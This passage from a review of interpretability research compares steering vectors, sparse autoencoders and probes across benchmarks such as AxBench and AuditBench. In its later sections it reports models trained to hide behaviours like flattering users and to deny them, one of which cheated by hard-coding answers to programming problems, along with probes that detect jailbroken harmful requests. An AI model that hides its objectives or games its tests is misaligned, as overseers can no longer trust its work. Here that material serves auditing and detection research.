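Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and tested it on five others. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations at several layers) | – | 0.741 |
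| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of random pairs' differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
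| Vector trained to predict the positive responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Probe weights were nearly the best at detection and nearly the worst at steering, which fits the example of a probe that cancels shared variation. Using the training data to choose SAE latents greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. A direction that works well for detecting a concept may therefore not work well for steering toward it, and anyone who needs to do both may need two different vectors.

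The detection scores also deserve some scepticism. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, well ahead of the SAE latents chosen by description, so the concepts must be fairly easy to spot from vocabulary alone.

On steering, difference in means beat SAE latents in 58.7 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, while ReFT-r1 beat them in 81.8 per cent. Difference in means may have scored lower because of the data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses and Gemma wrote the negative ones, and they answered different instructions, so the averages differ in writing style and subject as well as in the concept. CAA avoids this problem by using matched questions.

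Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, found that prompting also worked best on a very different task. They asked three models which of two round objects was more like a third, in size or in kind. Prompting produced more correct answers and more human-like judgements than difference in means, SAE latents or task vectors (activations copied from a prompt that contains the task).

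### What later trained vectors changed

The weakest method in AxBench, a vector trained simply to predict responses containing the concept, became one of the strongest within four months. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RePS and shares several authors with AxBench, used this method as a baseline. This time, the team also drew a random steering strength from a fixed list at each training step and tried 72 combinations of settings for each training loss.

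| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-trained vector, AxBench | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | – | – |
| Prediction-trained vector, retrained | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
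| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

(The 12B and 27B models are from the newer Gemma 3 family. They wrote longer answers about a different set of concepts, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the smaller models.)

On the Gemma 2 models, the prediction-trained vector's average rose from 0.026 to 0.650, while RePS added another 0.07. Random strengths probably account for part of the rise. Activations get longer from layer to layer, so a vector trained at a fixed strength of 1 has to grow a lot before it has any effect. Without random strengths, scores varied much more across combinations of settings. Anyone who compared RePS with the AxBench version of the baseline would have credited the new loss with a large improvement that came mostly from better training.

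RePS beat the retrained baseline in all six settings, so it is probably a little better. But its leads on the Gemma 3 models were only 0.011 and 0.041, and the team trained with a single seed. In a small check, the best scores from three identical runs differed by up to 0.05. For the same concept, the two losses produced vectors with similar directions. The clearest difference appeared when steering was too strong, with RePS producing phrases and sentence fragments while the baseline tended to repeat words.

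BiPO may be a better method than its poor scores suggest. AxBench tests unnatural behaviour, such as working apple trees into an answer about finance. Wu and colleagues suggest that BiPO fails at this because its loss keeps the steered model close to the original. BiPO's inventors had tested it on personas and truthfulness, where the target responses are less strange. The RePS team also trained BiPO at a fixed strength of 1, rather than at the random strengths they recommend for other methods. In December 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) still used BiPO to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user in Llama models.

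The RePS paper also lists changes that brought negligible gains: learning a separate strength for each token, varying the strength over the course of an answer, and asking another model to write new training examples for the cases that failed. Each could have become a small paper, but reporting them together in an appendix paragraph saves other groups from repeating the work.

By November 2026, a trained vector had performed almost as well as fine-tuning in a paired test. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a trained shift of the activations with LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The shift scored 0.867 and LoRA scored 0.914. LoRA led by 0.04 to 0.06 on each of three seeds, so its small advantage is probably real.

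### Choosing better SAE latents

The low SAE scores in AxBench prompted several attempts to choose latents differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that make the model write certain words. One latent in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary", but strengthening it has no useful effect and eventually makes the model repeat "school". Strengthening another makes the model write coherent sentences about hair.

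To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues multiply a latent's direction by the model's output matrix, which shows the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of those tokens the model now ranks highest. The *output score* is the rise in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The researchers keep only latents whose output score is above a threshold. On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, they report:

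| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they filtered anything. Filtering multiplied the score from their own unfiltered rerun by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the rerun scored higher because of different instructions or an unstable judge. The filter also drops concepts whose latents fail it, whereas the ReFT-r1 average includes every concept. The output score predicts well which latents will steer, but it doesn't help someone whose chosen concept has no suitable latent.

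A similar difficulty affects Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They labelled latents by comparing when each one fires with the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each match. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic description. Very sparse SAEs had no clear advantage over less sparse ones.

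AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a method can steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with an SAE and look for latents that steer well. Their result shows that bad labels caused part of the SAEs' failure in AxBench. This would matter most to a researcher who wants to know what a latent does. A developer with a particular behaviour in mind would still do better with a prompt or a trained vector.

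Other work also found fault with the usual selection methods. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's direction often worked about as well, so a short list of top scorers can miss useful ones. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimised sparse features directly and scored the results as AxBench does, on six levels of thinking from an educational scheme. For the "Understand" level it reports 0.950, against 0.907 for optimising ordinary activations and 0.752 for CAA. Most of the gain over CAA came from optimisation, and the rest came from using sparse features.

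### How reliably steering works

An average score can hide many inputs on which steering backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested CAA on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's personality and attitudes, using the same model and layer as Im and Li. Adding the vector made the intended answer less likely on about a third of questions. The share ranged from 3 per cent for the most steerable behaviours to 50 per cent for the least.

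The team also compared seven prompt formats for computing the vectors. The formats varied in whether the prompt already ended with an answer, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or included five worked examples. Vectors from all seven formats had a positive effect on average, and no format was clearly best. Yet the vectors often differed greatly between formats, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Redrawing a few hundred examples in the same format gave vectors with a similarity above 0.99, so sampling doesn't explain the differences.

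The estimator seems to matter more than the prompt format, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures. When Im and Li changed only the estimator, on the same model and layer, average accuracy moved by about 20 percentage points. The behaviour being steered matters at least as much as either choice, because even with difference in means, Im and Li's accuracy ranged from 62 to 90 per cent across behaviours.

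Braun and colleagues found two signs that a behaviour will be easy to steer: the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, and the positive and negative activations overlap little along the steering vector. Im and Li's squared-error objective helps to explain the first sign. Suppose the paired differences all have length one and their average cosine similarity with the steering vector is $c$. The difference in means then has length $c$, and adding it to the negatives removes a share $c^2$ of the average squared distance between negatives and positives. That share is 64 per cent if $c = 0.8$, but only 9 per cent if $c = 0.3$. Difference in means can therefore be the best constant vector by this standard and still reduce the distance only slightly.

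Researchers can check both signs before steering, which may save more effort than trying another recipe. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction. If that is right, better ways of estimating the vector won't make steering reliable for those behaviours.

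SAE latents also vary in how they respond to steering. In a nine-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7 per cent of the tested latents at layer 20 failed to respond even at the highest strength, compared with 46 per cent at layer 36.

### What improved control, and at what cost

Training the vector on the model's output improved control the most, as long as training covered a sensible range of steering strengths. Layer choice also mattered. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.322 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B but 0.158 at layer 31, although each layer had its own list of concepts. Changing the prompt format or replacing the prediction loss with RePS had much smaller effects.

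AxBench found that stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well for all the vectors it tested. At any given level of instruction-following, answers steered with ReFT-r1 included the concept best, so training improved this trade-off as well as the size of the effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found that methods ranked in the same order when answers also had to meet a minimum standard of fluency and instruction-following, but strict standards reduced the scores of the strongest steering methods the most.

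Steering can also damage answers that were already right. Im and Li looked separately at questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. Difference in means, which did best overall, lowered the probability of that answer on all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the probe's vector raised it on all seven, by 1 to 12 points. Steering only when a detector finds a problem might avoid this harm. The RePS team gained nothing from adjusting the strength for each token, but this is only weak evidence against that idea. Every AxBench instruction calls for the concept, so the benchmark has no inputs that should be left unsteered.

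These measurements cover the quality of the steered answers but give little evidence about whether the model gets worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering modestly reduced performance on other tasks. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests this directly by keeping one steering set-up fixed and measuring control, preserved ability and robustness under stress. The fixed set-up is closer to real use than AxBench's, which picks a new strength for each concept.

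A steering vector may be worth some loss of quality when users try to override a model's instructions. The RePS paper tested this by telling models to follow 20 simple rules, having users ask for the opposite, and scoring how well each method suppressed the unwanted behaviour. On the 27B model, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275, and one placed after it scored 0.135. The RePS vector scored 0.734 and the prediction-trained vector 0.700, so most of the advantage over prompting came from using a trained vector, rather than from RePS in particular.

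## SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks

Most of the comparisons so far are between SAEs. They can show that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU, but someone who wants to detect harmful requests also needs to know whether a linear probe would work as well as an SAE. In AxBench, simpler methods beat SAE latents at both detection and steering.

Most of the experiments below test only whether SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks, not whether newer SAE variants beat older ones. Newer variants could improve on older ones and still do worse than simpler methods, or they could beat simpler methods without improving on older ones.

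### Adding SAE probes to a set of baselines

Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to help with classification. A *dense probe*, which uses the whole activation, has thousands of weights to fit. If an SAE has already separated the activation into concepts, a probe can use just a few latents and fit far fewer weights. This should help most when training examples are few or unreliable.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers passed the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B through a JumpReLU SAE. They chose latents as in SAEBench's sparse probing, but trained the linear probe on 16 or 128 of them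 instead of one. The baselines, which used the activation directly, were an ordinary linear probe, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With so many probes, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. The team therefore imagined a practitioner who trains every available method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and uses only that one. They ran this procedure with the five baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. The difference in test score is what the SAEs are worth to the practitioner, and it can be negative. If the chosen baseline would have scored 0.90, but an SAE probe looks better in validation and then scores 0.89, having the SAE costs 0.01. (The score is the AUC, the same ranking measure that AxBench uses for detection, so guessing gives 0.5.)

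With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. The harder conditions didn't help the SAEs either:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
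| Label noise | Up to half the labels corrupted | No average gain over a linear probe |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered or translated, on eight datasets | Often worse than a linear probe |

For label noise and shifted data, the team compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. They repeated every experiment except the shifted-data test on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs and again found no advantage from using SAEs.

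A latent can become less accurate when the test data shifts. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic description mentions living rooms and parlours but not this limitation.

Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to to the baselines, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of the apparent improvement came from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with baselines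 that used only its last token.

### Eight designs in order of release

The same study tested whether newer SAE designs make better probes. It used SAEBench's SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The eight designs were two versions of ReLU plus Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, P-anneal and Matryoshka. For each design, the researchers averaged the AUC over all datasets at each sparsity level, then took the highest average.

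Newer SAE designs scored slightly higher in probing, but the trend was not statistically significant and explained little of the variation in scores. There may have been a similar slight improvement in the harder conditions. Over about 14 months, much better reconstruction brought little or no improvement in probing. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

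With only eight designs on one layer of one small model, this test could miss a modest improvement. Sparsity may also matter. On Gemma-2-9B, SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, whereas SAEBench found the clearest differences in fidelity at low L0. The variants may therefore have improved most at sparsities that work less well for probing.

### Detecting harmful requests under unfamiliar jailbreaks

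In 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind Gated and JumpReLU SAEs tested SAEs on a task closer to AI safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B's chat version wanted something harmful. Some prompts included a *jailbreak*, text designed to get past a model's refusal. Others quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The probes then had to handle unfamiliar data:

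| | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Innocent tasks | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

A dense linear probe trained on 4,046 examples had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the 3,850 unfamiliar examples. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, thinking that a few meaningful latents would pick up fewer accidental patterns than a dense probe.

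The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. A dense probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data.

The original SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's own responses, so Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and separately fine-tuned the old ones. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, or including the probe's own training prompts, made no significant difference. These were all JumpReLU SAEs, so the experiment doesn't show whether another variant would have done better.

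The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect, because the team had used SAE latents to find flaws in the data, and removing them also helped the dense probe. For example, a latent for question marks separated the two sources because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by running a linear probe over ordinary text and looking at the tokens where it scored highest. But they found SAEs considerably more convenient for this, and a single probe might reveal only the strongest misleading pattern.

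Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for now, and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Besides the probing result, which would not have persuaded them on its own, they cited the AxBench results, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and a study in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at unlearning. They still saw SAEs as useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. For future variants, they recommended putting less effort into improving the sparsity-fidelity curve and more into fixing specific failures, and gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

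Their post also included a new variant, which helps with a question the JumpReLU paper left open: whether JumpReLU's lead over Gated depended on latents that fire very often. The usual penalty charges a latent in proportion to $\omega$, the share of tokens on which it fires. The new one charges

$$\omega\left(1 + \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the penalty for a latent that fires on 1 per cent of tokens is 0.011 instead of 0.01, but for one that fires on 20 per cent it is 0.6 instead of 0.2. This change removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse, so JumpReLU still compared favourably with Gated and TopK. Its lead therefore doesn't seem to depend much on those latents. The team wasn't sure that the new penalty was an improvement overall and offered it in one section of a blog post as an idea for others to build on.

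### What a strong baseline counts against

Sam Marks replied that the probing results might be more informative about interpretability in general than about SAEs. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, sparse probes might not generalise better than dense ones even with an SAE that perfectly separates the model's concepts. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post similarly argued that if a task depends on many simple concepts, a probe limited to a few latents will struggle even when every latent is correct, while a dense probe can combine as many weak clues as it needs.

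When a simple method matches an SAE, Marks argued, the SAE's success is less impressive than it seemed, and there are also fewer tasks that need interpretability at all. Which conclusion matters more depends on the baseline:

- In an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, searching its training data by meaning worked well. That mainly lowers the value of interpretability as a whole.
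- When researchers use a linear probe to find flaws in a dataset, they are arguably doing interpretability already. The credit then passes from SAEs to another interpretability method.
- When a linear probe serves only as a classifier, Marks doesn't count it as interpretability. Its victory in the DeepMind test therefore counts against the whole approach.

Neel Nanda answered that the size of the gap was still bad news for SAEs. He argued that either the model doesn't use harmful intent as a concept or the SAEs failed to find it, and that either way SAEs are less useful for a task that matters. He also stressed that many disappointing results together had changed his mind. Both positions seem right within their scope. The experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but strong evidence that a developer who wants to detect harmful requests should start with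 a dense probe.

Marks thought SAEs would be better used to remove an unwanted concept when no labelled data isolates it. For example, a researcher could find and switch off the gender latents that a biased profession classifier relies on, like the one in SAEBench, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, so an SAE's success there is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often face this problem, since they could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

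### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

A variant that makes latents easier to understand might still be worthwhile if understandable latents also gave better control. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs, using five designs at six sparsities on each of three models. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with AxBench's method.

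They measured the relationship between interpretability and steering with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The result was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship.

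Some of this correlation may come from differences in sparsity. Among SAEs with about the same L0, the correlation averaged only 0.17, and the confidence interval included zero. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs but slightly negative at the two highest levels of L0. An interpretability score is therefore a poor way to choose between two designs for steering, especially when many latents are active.

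The average steering scores, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, also don't follow the order in which the designs appeared:

| Model | ReLU | Gated | TopK | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.142 | 0.131 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.183 | 0.132 | 0.192 | 0.155 | 0.194 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.161 |

ReLU had the worst reconstruction of the designs in SAEBench, but it steered better than Gated and JumpReLU on all three models. TopK matched or beat ReLU on all three. The differences are small, however, and none of the designs comes close to prompting's scores in AxBench.

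Choosing latents differently had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues strengthened one latent at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's most likely next token. Keeping latents that caused large changes raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Some of this increase probably reflects luck, because they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

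The paper describes its selection method as 52.52 per cent better than the output score of Arad and colleagues, but this figure is misleading. It is the difference between the two methods' average gains in steering score over no selection, which were 127.6 per cent for the new method and 75.1 per cent for the output score. Comparing the two methods' scores directly gives an average improvement of about 30 per cent.

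### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Training a probe or writing a prompt requires knowing which concept to look for. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without that knowledge. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference explains why SAEs have done badly on tasks that involve acting on known concepts and well on tasks that involve discovering unknown ones.

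Their main example is generating hypotheses about text, such as what makes people click on a headline. Researchers convert each headline into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and train an SAE on the embeddings. A statistical model then selects the latents that best predict clicks. For each selected latent, a language model compares headlines that activate it with headlines that don't, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more clicks.

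Errors in the latents do less harm when researchers use them to generate hypotheses than when they use them for detection. If a latent misses half the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too. But once researchers have used the latent to form a hypothesis about protests, they can label the headlines directly and test it without the SAE.

In an earlier study led by Movva, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases. It also beat the same procedure without the SAE step, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is the strongest evidence that SAEs can beat simpler methods at a practical task, although it comes from people who developed the method and now advocate it. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified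 Covariates* (2026), other researchers extend the method by changing the selection step to account for additional variables that the user specifies. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) used SAE latents to find topics in a collection of documents. Its method was comparable to existing topic models on standard benchmarks and better on abstract or short texts.

These results support SAEs in general, not the newer variants in particular. Peng and colleagues group TopK, Matryoshka and related methods together and compare them with other approaches. A ReLU SAE might generate hypotheses just as well, or Matryoshka's more reliable general latents might give it an advantage.

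Discovery tasks such as *model diffing* can have strong baselines too. Model diffing looks for unexpected differences in behaviour between two models, such as a model before and after an update. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved method using only a language model performed about as well as an SAE-based one and tended to describe the differences at a more abstract level.

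Auditing a model for hidden behaviour is the discovery task closest to AI safety, and the results for SAEs are worse on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses about the behaviour.

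With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many unfinished texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target model. They did help with one model sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

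The agent may not have made good use of the SAE's output. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed latents about the format of such problems, and the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think the way a tool presents its results matters as much as the underlying method, and that presentation may matter less as agents improve. They tested only one set of SAEs, so a different variant or a better way of presenting the latents might help.

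AuditBench also shows how much the examples used to build a steering vector can matter. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same calculation to build two kinds of vector from contrasting prompts. Vectors based on prompts that drew out confessions were among the most useful tools that work on a model's internal states. Vectors based on honest and dishonest responses lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

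## Controls and repeat runs: can the measurements tell variants apart?

Many reported differences between SAE variants are a few hundredths of a point on some metric. Interpreting such a small gap requires knowing what an SAE that had learned very little would score, and how much scores vary between runs with different seeds. Most comparisons so far lack one or both of these. Several groups measured them in 2026, and the results weaken part of the evidence for the newer variants, including part of Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench.

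### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions that served as controls:

- In the *frozen-decoder* SAE, every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the *soft-frozen* SAE, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
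- In the *frozen-encoder* SAE, the encoder's weights stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the standard metrics reflect learned features, ordinary SAEs should clearly beat all three controls. According to the paper's summary, the controls matched them on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The causal editing test is RAVEL, from SAEBench.

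These figures use the best control for each metric. No single control did that well on everything, as the detailed results for BatchTopK show. They are averages over three seeds, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
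| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is much worse than the trained SAE at editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which has the lowest five-latent probing score in the table. The soft-frozen SAE's reconstruction also leaves 21.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8 per cent for the trained SAE, so its squared error is about 45 per cent higher.

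Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with JumpReLU, at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. Three seeds are too few to detect a moderate difference, so the other 19 comparisons don't show that the controls are equally good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the editing scores of trained and control SAEs all cluster near 0.5 at the two sites other than layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only layer 12 is therefore informative about editing, and there only the soft-frozen SAEs did about as well as the trained ones.

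### What the near-random controls still learn

A frozen-decoder SAE still has a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when and how strongly each latent fires, and sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on that. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of one of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction. Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights throughout and a threshold that gave it the same L0.

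| Metric | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE for steering or editing but doesn't change the first two metrics. The frozen decoder's good probing score is therefore much less surprising. It shows that an encoder can learn useful firing patterns when the decoder's directions are random, and that probing scores don't measure those directions.

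The fully random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on every metric except TPP, where the trained SAE's score was close to zero and noisy. But the random SAE's probing score of 0.744 is high for an SAE that has learned nothing, since guessing would give about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because some of the tens of thousands of latents will track almost any concept by chance, and the probe uses the best ones. Training adds only 0.114 to that score, which leaves little room for differences between variants. On automated interpretability, the random SAE's 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no".

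The soft-frozen SAE is a more serious challenge, because RAVEL does depend on the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any latent starting within reach of a given feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but a latent can still turn a long way towards it. Suppose it starts along $u$, at right angles to a feature $f$, both of length one. The direction

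$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal about a feature.

The team also raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, so that a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with it. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the one-latent probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. A similarity of 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical chance level, so these SAEs aren't random either. But the result shows that an SAE can score well on editing without latents that point closely along the model's features. Treating a labeled latent's direction as *the* direction of a concept therefore relies on an assumption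 that RAVEL doesn't test.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. Other tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a study by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues of a known mechanism in a small language model. The mechanism finds the right name to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to". Changing a few latents gave much less control over this mechanism in SAEs with frozen decoders than in trained ones.

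*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072) and the same L0, on tasks of finding the matching item in a list. The score is the average of one divided by the correct item's rank, so always ranking it second would give 0.5. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random one, which did worse than the original activations.

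An earlier control randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that a random model's activations still contain the identity of the current token. An SAE can therefore learn latents that fire on a single word, which are the easiest to explain. These scores are a poor way to compare variants unless researchers also check how many latents represent more than a single word.

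### Two synthetic tests with opposite winners

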